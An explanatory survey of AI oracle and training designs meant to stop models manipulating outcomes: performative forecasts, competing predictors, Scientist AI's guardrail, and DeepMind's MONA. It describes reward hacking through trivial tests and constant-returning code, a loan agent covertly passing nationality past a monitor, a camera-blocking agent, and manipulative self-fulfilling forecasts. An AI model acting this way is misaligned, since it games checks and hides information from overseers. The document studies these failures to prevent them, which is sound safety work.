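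The discussion then turned to what the network would learn. Training could produce a network that minimises the true distance between answer and label, or one that minimises whatever number the scorer outputs. The two behave identically in every episode without hacking, so training can't select for one over the other. Even the first might try to change the label. The designer needs a network that ignores its influence on the label even when it has some, which one participant called a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. Selection across episodes could also reward influence on later questions, as copying between networks did on Krueger and colleagues' news site.

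### Language models as oracles

Language models learn mostly from text that their own outputs never influenced. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that this training doesn't settle whether a model will take account of its own influence when it predicts the future, because no training example rewards or penalises it for doing so.

As one remedy, Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its output. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecasting system, so a good predictor may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control, and then predict text from that world. It would be safer for people to commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result, and to ask about a world in which it did. But the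 model might suspect that someone had tampered with the generator. Other AI systems might also still be forecasting what this model would have said, so its unread answer could affect the world through them. The researchers are pessimistic about the approach and see more hope in asking about worlds with no powerful AI.

No published work appears to have tested a counterfactual oracle on a large model. The nearest practice is training language models on real outcomes. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), models generated several lines of reasoning for each question, and training favoured those whose forecasts came closer to what happened. If nobody acts on a training forecast before the outcome is known, it works like an erased answer. The method makes forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't test how a model behaves when its forecasts can influence events.

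### Forecasts that stay true once people read them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, which anyone reading it knows is false. An investor who reads that a company will make 6 and plans accordingly will be wrong, because the company will make 7.8. People consult an oracle to act on what they learn, so Heitzig would rather let the forecast influence the outcome and look for one that is still correct after publication.

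Such forecasts are performative predictions, which change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose customers rearrange their finances to get better credit ratings, until the bank's predictions of credit risk stop working. Learning from people who respond to forecasts is also hard. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that in the worst case, the people in the training sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail. A model can therefore look accurate on an app's existing users and be wrong about everyone else.

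A forecast that remains correct after people read it is a fixed point. If $f(p)$ is the probability of an event after people read the forecast $p$, a fixed point satisfies $f(p) = p$. There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

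$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. A proper scoring rule would pick out the truth if the forecast had no influence, but here it does something else. The table applies a standard one, the quadratic score, on which 1 is perfect:

| Forecast | Probability of a run once people read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
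| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximised this score would forecast a bank run with certainty, and announcing that forecast would make a run very likely. The forecast would also be wrong by more than five percentage points, even though three accurate forecasts were available.

#### Why the best score is rarely at a fixed point

Suppose the AI starts at a fixed point and moves its forecast slightly. Its expected score $S(p, f(p))$ changes for two reasons:

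$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p, f(p)) = \partial_1 S(p, f(p)) + \partial_2 S(p, f(p))\, f'(p)$$

The first term is the loss from misreporting, which is zero at a fixed point because a proper rule is at its maximum there. The second term is the gain from making the event more predictable, and it is usually not zero. A small exaggeration therefore loses almost nothing through inaccuracy and usually gains more through predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best report is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

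They also ask whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules keep the error of the best report as small as the designer likes. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on one might forecast poorly where little reward is at stake. They also still give the best score to either the highest or the lowest fixed point, which for the bank is 90% or 10%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under the quadratic score missed the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10.

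Changing what the AI optimises works better than changing the rule. Suppose each round of training treats the outcome as given, adjusts only the forecast, and is followed by publication of the new forecast. Repeating this can lead to a fixed point. For the bank, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, and one of 70% drifts up to 90%. The first forecast determines where the process settles, and no step favours a more predictable world.

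Ordinary training on past outcomes works this way, so the manipulative forecasts in the table need some further cause. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition or selection between models might favour those whose forecasts come true. A model trained only on past outcomes might start to exploit its influence once it has some.

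### Predictors that compete

Hudson's remedy begins by asking for conditional forecasts of what will happen under each action the user might take. A forecast about a given action can't change the outcome by changing which action the user takes. But the predictor can now steer the user towards whichever action is easier to predict.

Suppose the user wants an outcome that has a probability of 50% under action A and 25% under action B. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Honest forecasts lead the user to choose A, for an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B, which is more predictable, and the expected score rises to −0.56. An earlier result by Othman and Sandholm shows that no scoring rule for a single predictor avoids this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the user always takes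 the action that looks best.

With two predictors, Hudson rewards each one with its own score minus the other's. Choosing a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither gains from it. Suppose one predictor still reports 20% for A while the other reports the true 50%, and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The user chooses A. The honest predictor's expected score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and both predictors forecast it correctly. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

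Hudson also trained small models in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training signal that included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. Without the zero-sum rule, the models got better at forecasting the outcome of whichever action the user took, but their forecasts across all actions got worse after an early improvement, and the user's results stopped improving. With the rule, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. The rule also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. One version of the rule, which compared two forecasts from the same model, worked faster than cutting the part of the training signal that ran through the user's choice. Hudson has yet to test the rule on real-world data.

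### Answering with a set

Heitzig addresses the choice between fixed points directly. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, funding and effort drop, and the chance of success becomes 10%. Announcing 90% is also self-fulfilling, as is announcing 80%, though only precariously. The question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among these figures, yet its choice decides the startup's future. A capable system could learn to use that freedom for its own ends.

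In Heitzig's proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities and a fixed rule determines the set. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. The founder may narrow $C$ down to any smaller set $C'$ and act on that, so the answer should hold up whichever she picks. Heitzig therefore requires

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

and has the oracle report the smallest set that satisfies this. A theorem about ordered sets, due to Knaster and Tarski, guarantees that one exists. It always includes $f(\emptyset)$, the probability of success if the oracle declines to answer, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to a single number.

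The answer is simplest when the oracle may report only intervals. Suppose that higher forecasts never lower the chance of success, that small changes in a forecast have small effects, and that people's reaction to a range always falls between their lowest and highest reactions to single figures in it. The interval then runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there. If the startup's baseline is 40%, the forecasts drift down to 10%, so the oracle reports "between 10% and 40%". For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, it would report a range from 6 to 10.5. If an investor acted on the midpoint, 8.25, the profit would be 9.15, which is inside the range.

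The startup's interval leaves out 90%, although a confident forecast of 90% would have come true. Heitzig defends the omission on the grounds that a reader who starts from the baseline would never reach 90%, but the founder might still want to know about it. A variant of the rule that includes every fixed point gives 10% to 90%, which provides her with very little information. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest set can also be awkward to use. In a worked example where vague answers unsettle the founder, the set is the range from 10% to about 26% plus scattered values up to 40%.

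To compute any of these sets, the oracle has to predict how people would react to many answers it never gives, but only the announced answer has an observed outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Holtman's blank screens raise a similar difficulty, but a few random erasures can show what happens without an answer, while the set-valued oracle needs the reaction to every set it considers. Heitzig offers the rule as a tie-breaker for Scientist AI, the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) for a predictor that never learns from the effects of its answers.

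## A predictor never trained on the effects of its answers: Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that learns from a fixed set of past records and gets no training signal from anything its answers cause. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, learns from events that follow its answers, so people have to leave some of those answers unread. Scientist AI's developer is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Bengio and colleagues proposed the design that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* sets out the formal case for its safety. Although the predictor isn't trained on the effects of its answers, LawZero expects in *The Case for Scientist AI* that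 it will be able to forecast them when asked.

### From recorded claims to probabilities

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people wrote, so it picks up their mistakes and goals along with their knowledge. Scientist AI's pipeline first rewrites the text as records of who claimed what, where and when. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with pages stating that the Earth is flat. A model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, but in the rewritten dataset each page is only evidence that someone made the claim. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as facts, and nearly everything else enters as a claim.

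The predictor, $Q$, then estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior (the probability before seeing the data) with how likely the data would be if the statement were true and if it were false. Suppose half of the products of some type are safe, and companies call their product safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. A company's claim that its product is safe then raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 54%. If the product has also passed a test that 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to 84%.

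Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for most questions, so training approximates it. The training loss is zero only when $Q$ matches the posterior on every question, and it penalises probabilities that contradict one another. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unstated facts that might account for the records. When a record contains a claim, these facts must include whether the claim is true. The predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over these facts. If someone asks whether the product would pass a second, independent test of the same kind, averaging gives 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79, and the direct answer should agree.

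The paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no algorithm for doing so. The predictor can't start from an existing language model because it must be trained only on rewritten data. The paper suggests, however, that fine-tuning an existing model could provide early evidence about the design.

### The guardrail

The predictor only returns probabilities. Program code around it, called the scaffold, decides whether to release them. Before releasing an answer $q$, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a harmful event $H$, which the designers have specified, would be with and without the release:

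$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid do(\text{release } q)) - \text{logit}\, Q(H \mid do(\text{no answer}))$$

Here $\text{logit}\, p$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1% (an invented figure), $\Delta$ would be about 3.7, and the user would get no prediction.

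Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the same check on an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with preset limits. The formal safety argument covers only the predictor and leaves agents built around it to future work.

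The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor consistently underestimated one kind of harm, the guardrail would release its answers, so training must not create an incentive for such underestimates.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Consequence-invariant training does not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This restriction applies to the loss, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version, or checkpoint, to keep. It covers effects that someone has observed, predicted or merely wants.

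| Use of an answer's effects | Status |
|---|---|
| Rewarding the predictor for an outcome its answers brought about | forbidden |
| Keeping the checkpoint with the smallest error after deployment | forbidden |
| Training the predictor to forecast what publishing an answer would cause | allowed |
| Withholding an answer because of its predicted harm | allowed, in the scaffold |
| Recording the effects of old answers in the dataset for a new training run | allowed |

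The rule on checkpoints addresses the failure on Krueger and colleagues' news site. There, copying the most accurate networks rewarded influence over users, even though no weight update did.

The predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers by treating each published answer as an intervention. It learns to estimate $Q(y \mid x, do(\tilde Q(a \mid b) = q))$, the probability of $y$ given $x$ if the scaffold published $q$ as its answer to a question about $a$ given $b$. Publishing an answer can change the predictor's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. No training signal may pass back through the published answer into the network.

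One way to do this is to split the loss in two. The first part fits the predictor's explanations to past records. The second holds those explanations fixed and fits the forecasts to them, so an error in a forecast can't change how the predictor explains the past.

The paper also defines the property mathematically, as a symmetry. If someone relabels possible futures that are equally likely given the past, training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. The paper's example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore drive the marker to +5 while always predicting accurately, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

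Swapping left and right turns this predictor into one that drives the marker to −5. A consequence-invariant predictor must be unchanged by the swap. If it pushes the marker right from −3, it must push the marker left from 3, so it can't aim for +5. It could still aim for 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. Outside such toy worlds, the protection depends on how many symmetries of this kind exist. The paper does not analyse this, and it describes the requirement as hard to certify from a predictor's behaviour.

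### How this differs from erasing answers

Fornasiere and colleagues draw on the counterfactual oracle, but Scientist AI closes the channel at a different point. The oracle learns only about a world without its forecasts, whereas Scientist AI's predictor gets no reward from later events. People can therefore read every answer the predictor gives, and they can ask it what reading an answer would change. For the fictional company that would make a profit of 6 without a forecast, the oracle answers 6. An accurate Scientist AI predictor could add that publishing 6 would raise the profit to 7.8.

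The drawback is a lack of data. The oracle learns the true answer to its question after each erasure, but Scientist AI's predictor has to infer the effects of a new forecast from past cases. Fornasiere and colleagues call inferring these effects accurately an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests creating small situations in which published predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

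### A bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached zero loss, it would produce the posterior, which the paper proves is consequence-invariant. Real training stops short of zero loss, and many different predictors can have the same loss. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers set. These odds are calculated from the posterior, so the definition excludes hazards that the data don't reveal.

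The safety theorem sorts predictors into bands by loss. At every step of training, it bounds the probability of having a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The table uses invented numbers, given as dangerous predictors per million:

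| Loss band | At initialisation | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.1 | ×1 |
| Middle | 1 | 20 | ×20 |
| Low | 0.2 | 10 | ×50 |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, so the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. If 90% of training runs ended in the low band and 10% in the middle one, the actual probability would be 11 in a million. The bound is higher because it multiplies the worst share by the worst increase, even though they come from different bands. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

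The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes a limit on how far training can raise the share. Nobody has measured either factor, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them within a narrow band, but a search that found none would not prove it. Random sampling is unlikely to help with the bands that matter most, because randomly initialised networks almost never have the low loss that training reaches.

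#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The paper argues that serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In its example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. If each user's decline takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly passes, the predictor must make 10,000 such errors. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

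The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But in a neural network, the same weights produce all 10,000 estimates. If one predictor in a hundred generally underestimated the harm of flattery, and that was enough to let the damage happen, the share would be 1%. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie in directions where the network can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

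The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on consequence-invariance. No direct training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size. The paper proposes checking whether, among predictors with similar loss, such features predict proxies for dangerous behaviour.

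#### When the ideal predictor is unsafe

Even a perfect predictor could be dangerous, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, which is below the threshold. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, and a risk of one in a thousand becomes 13%. If this made the posterior dangerous, nearly every predictor close to it would be dangerous too, and more accurate training would not help. The paper therefore adds the condition that the posterior must be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment. Designers have to check or assume this for each use.

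### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

One objection is that a network can develop goals that its training never rewarded. The paper replies that a predictor acting on a harmful goal would have to get many estimates of harm wrong in a coordinated way, and the bound covers that pattern whatever its cause. This reply is only as strong as the case that both factors are small. The fixed dataset does remove one known cause of unrewarded behaviour, because the predictor's answers can't change the data it is learning from. Some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents learned to cooperate because their experience depended on their own earlier moves.

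A predictor might also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI explains its answers in natural-language statements, and the probabilities it assigns to them affect the final answer. An explanation that merely sounds convincing should therefore be inconsistent with the predictor's other probabilities and raise the loss. This doesn't help with beliefs that the network cannot express in its explanations. The paper concedes that such beliefs could exist, and again relies on the bound to make harmful use of them unlikely.

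### Later versions and self-fulfilling answers

New versions of the predictor will need new data, which will include events that earlier answers influenced. The paper allows these events into the dataset for later training runs as ordinary records. Training therefore never rewards a predictor for shaping its successor's data, but the influence can still accumulate. If a forecast of a bank run causes one, the next version trains on data that includes the bank run, and it may misjudge banks unless the data also includes the forecast.

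Selection could also return if developers kept building on whichever versions had forecast best in use, because they would then be choosing predictors by their error after deployment. The theorem covers one training run and one predictor, and the paper leaves interactions between several predictors to future work.

The scaffold also has to choose when several answers would each come true once published. The paper requires it to follow written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future, and Heitzig's set-valued answer would avoid the choice. Publishing the less harmful of two self-fulfilling forecasts still steers events. The predictor also estimates the harm, so an error could lead the scaffold to bring about the worse outcome.

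### Experiments so far

Support for Scientist AI is theoretical. No published experiment appears to have trained its predictor or tested consequence-invariant training. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as guardrails for other companies' AI systems.

LawZero's research page lists one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so the researchers discuss whether a model could notice that it is in training. The experiment doesn't test any part of the Scientist AI design.

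*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an outside study, tests one property that the design is meant to have. Potash asked seven ordinary models for the probability of an event, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it by averaging over a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful, which the models had to judge from the source's record. In the product example, this would mean comparing the direct answer about the second test with the 0.79 that averaging gives.

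For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap of 0.80 in log-odds on its hardest set of questions, equal to the difference between 50% and 69%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equal average gaps. GLM's came mostly from sensitivity to the question's wording, so averaging repeated answers would reduce them, while Gemini's largely persisted across wordings.

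In every model, larger gaps accompanied larger errors relative to the true probability. Penalising inconsistency, as Scientist AI's training is meant to do, would therefore target a real weakness. Checking for inconsistency can also flag unreliable answers when the truth is unknown. But the best ordinary models are already nearly consistent without that training, and none of Potash's questions gave a model any way to influence the event it was predicting.

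## Removing later rewards: MONA in language models

MONA restricts training less than Scientist AI does, and applies to agents that act in several steps. Each action can earn reward for its immediate result, but later rewards never train it. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer, either a person or another model, forecasts how useful each action will be, and this forecast counts as part of the action's reward. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* sets out the method, which develops Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal to train agents on approval of their actions.

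MONA is meant for agents whose strategies people can't judge. In a match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder. A baffling move does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what the designer wants, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA tries to make training reinforce only strategies whose benefits an overseer could see in advance, whereas the usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward.

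### Hacks that take one step or several

A chatbot that gets a high rating by flattering its user has hacked its reward in a single step. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn a high total reward only in combination. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests earn it little unless it then writes code that passes them, and careless code scores well only if the tests are easy.

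MONA addresses only multi-step hacks. The team argues that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans. There are many more possible plans than single actions, and a plan's early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no person has seen before.

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest total of present and expected future reward:

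$$\arg\max_{a}\left(r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

The discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can reduce the weight of distant rewards. Short-sighted, or myopic, optimisation drops the sum and keeps only $r(s_i,a)$. MONA then adds the overseer's approval:

$$\arg\max_{a}\left(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made without observing what the action leads to. The frozen click model for recommenders is a special case with approval and no reward from the environment. To train a neural network this way, a programmer cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs a standard learning algorithm.

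Here is an invented example with two steps:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests, because the extra 0.4 for the code outweighs the 0.1 lost on the tests. MONA trains the first step using only the reward for the tests, which is 0.8 for easy ones and 0.9 for thorough ones, so it favors the thorough tests. It then trains the agent to write the best code it can for them. The MONA agent's recorded total is lower, but 0.6 on thorough tests may well indicate a better program than 1.0 on easy ones.

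This result depends on the overseer's rating. If easy tests earned 0.95, MONA would also train the agent to write them. The result also depends on how the task is divided into steps. If the agent wrote the tests and the code in one reply, the whole 1.8 would arrive in a single step, and MONA would train the agent to write easy tests. The team therefore advises designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself.

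### Which incentives remain

The proof in *MONA* applies the path criterion for instrumental control incentives to one action at a time. In the diagram for ordinary training, arrows run from the action to the next state, on to later states, and from each state to a reward that counts towards the action's training. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all these states and rewards. In MONA's diagram, later rewards don't count, so no path runs from the action through a later state to a reward that does. The agent still has an incentive to control the next state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

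An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is. Like decoupled approval, MONA trains the agent to maximise a current rating, but it doesn't separate the action taken from the action rated.

The theorem also describes only the training objective. A model may have acquired long-range goals elsewhere in its training, and the team doesn't guarantee that it won't pursue them. Training several MONA agents and keeping the one with the highest total reward could accidentally bring the incentive back, just as copying brought it back on Krueger and colleagues' news site.

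### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment turned the example about tests and code into a training task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google model from 2024. The team prepared 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. The model then saw its tests and wrote the code. Its reward was the share of tests the code passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

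Nobody rated how well the tests covered the problem. Rewards for tests also had only a tenth of the weight of rewards for code, which strengthens the incentive to write easy tests in ordinary training. With this weight, the easy tests in the invented example would lead 1.08 to 0.69. The weight doesn't change MONA's choice, because 0.09 is still more than 0.08.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, in ten runs each. Models from ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did worse on a separate set of good tests not used in training.

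The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer obvious mistakes. But for a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of words, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and a lone space. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs just returned the one constant needed to pass all ten tests.

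Because the rating did not depend on coverage, MONA's reward did not favour thorough tests over simple ones. It may even have favoured simple tests, which are easier to get right, as some of the MONA agent's more ambitious tests had wrong expected answers. The agent's tests probably stayed varied because the model started out writing reasonably varied tests and gained little reward by simplifying them.

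#### A model told to program badly

The starting model already solved problems like these well, so training would have had little to improve. The team therefore told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Training then taught it to do well despite the prompt.

This makes the improvement under MONA harder to interpret, because some of it may come from recovering a skill the prompt had suppressed. The team believes the prompt also affected what the model tried during training. Without the prompt, ordinary training still led to the multi-step hack and MONA still did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

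### Loan decisions and a monitor

In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application for a later decision-maker, and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A fixed model monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality, including indirect ones.

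The team built a bias into the data. They first marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these labels. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was

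$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

In five runs, MONA reached roughly this score. The agent given ordinary training scored well above it, which should have been impossible without information about nationality. The monitor's average penalties for both agents' summaries were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to pass nationality on to its later decision undetected.

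To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else alone, including the answer they counted as correct. An agent that decided by nationality alone would see its reward fall from 1 to −1, while an agent that ignored nationality would get the same reward as before. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, and the MONA agent's did not.

The penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed its sign, so the monitor rewarded such mentions, but the ordinary agent still passed on nationality covertly. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can produce hidden communication, but not that training against a monitor caused it.

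Another language experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. Agents trained on the whole series could have gained by taking turns winning at low prices. They tried this during training but settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

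### Blocking the camera

Both successful language experiments had only two steps. To study longer plans, the team used Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

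To calculate approval, the researchers computed the best policy for a reward that penalised pushing in the second box, then used the value of each state under this policy, sometimes with random noise added. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With very noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

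The team also varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The agent could safely plan further ahead when it needed more boxes. To choose a horizon from this result, a designer would need to know the length of the shortest hack, which nobody knows for a real task.

The researchers derived this approval from a reward for the right behaviour, which a real designer would lack. The grid world is therefore better evidence about the horizon than about whether real overseers could supply good approval. The experiment does show that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, not just which behaviour the agent tries. When the researchers started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA training taught it to push in one box and stop.

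#### Why the foresight must not add up

Accurate approval did not prevent hacking when the agent planned many steps ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) doesn't discuss MONA, but it gives a general reason for caution about combining such approval with long-term planning. If a reward includes even a little expected future reward, an agent that optimises over the long term can go badly wrong, because it can repeatedly collect reward for an expected outcome without ever reaching that outcome.

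Their example has a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent has to wait again, for 100 steps on average. Each loop earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the overseer scores the intermediate state at 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal, the loop appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. A long-term optimiser would then stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step. An agent that compares only its next actions would move on to the goal, as long as the overseer values the goal more than the intermediate state.

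Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed because the learned reward was high there.

A longer horizon can also lower an agent's total reward. In a three-step problem in *MONA*, an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 and one that plans two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The one-step agent takes the first path because 1 is more than −1, and the two-step agent takes the second because 9 is more than −9. This is one reason the researchers could not prove that shortening the horizon always makes an agent safer. An agent might also complete the first half of a hack because it looks good for other reasons, and then need little planning to finish the rest.

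### Approval that depends on outcomes

To judge whether a loan summary is useful, an overseer could give it to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and use the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The copy never learns, so the agent can't coordinate with its own later self.

The team tried this in the loan experiment, and the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without being told it. If a neutral summary leads to an average reward of 0.4 and one that conveys nationality leads to 0.8 (an invented figure), approval based on the outcome is twice as high for the second. MONA had closed the route through the agent's own later decision, but the fixed model's decision now lies between the summary and the approval in the causal diagram, so the agent has an incentive to control that decision.

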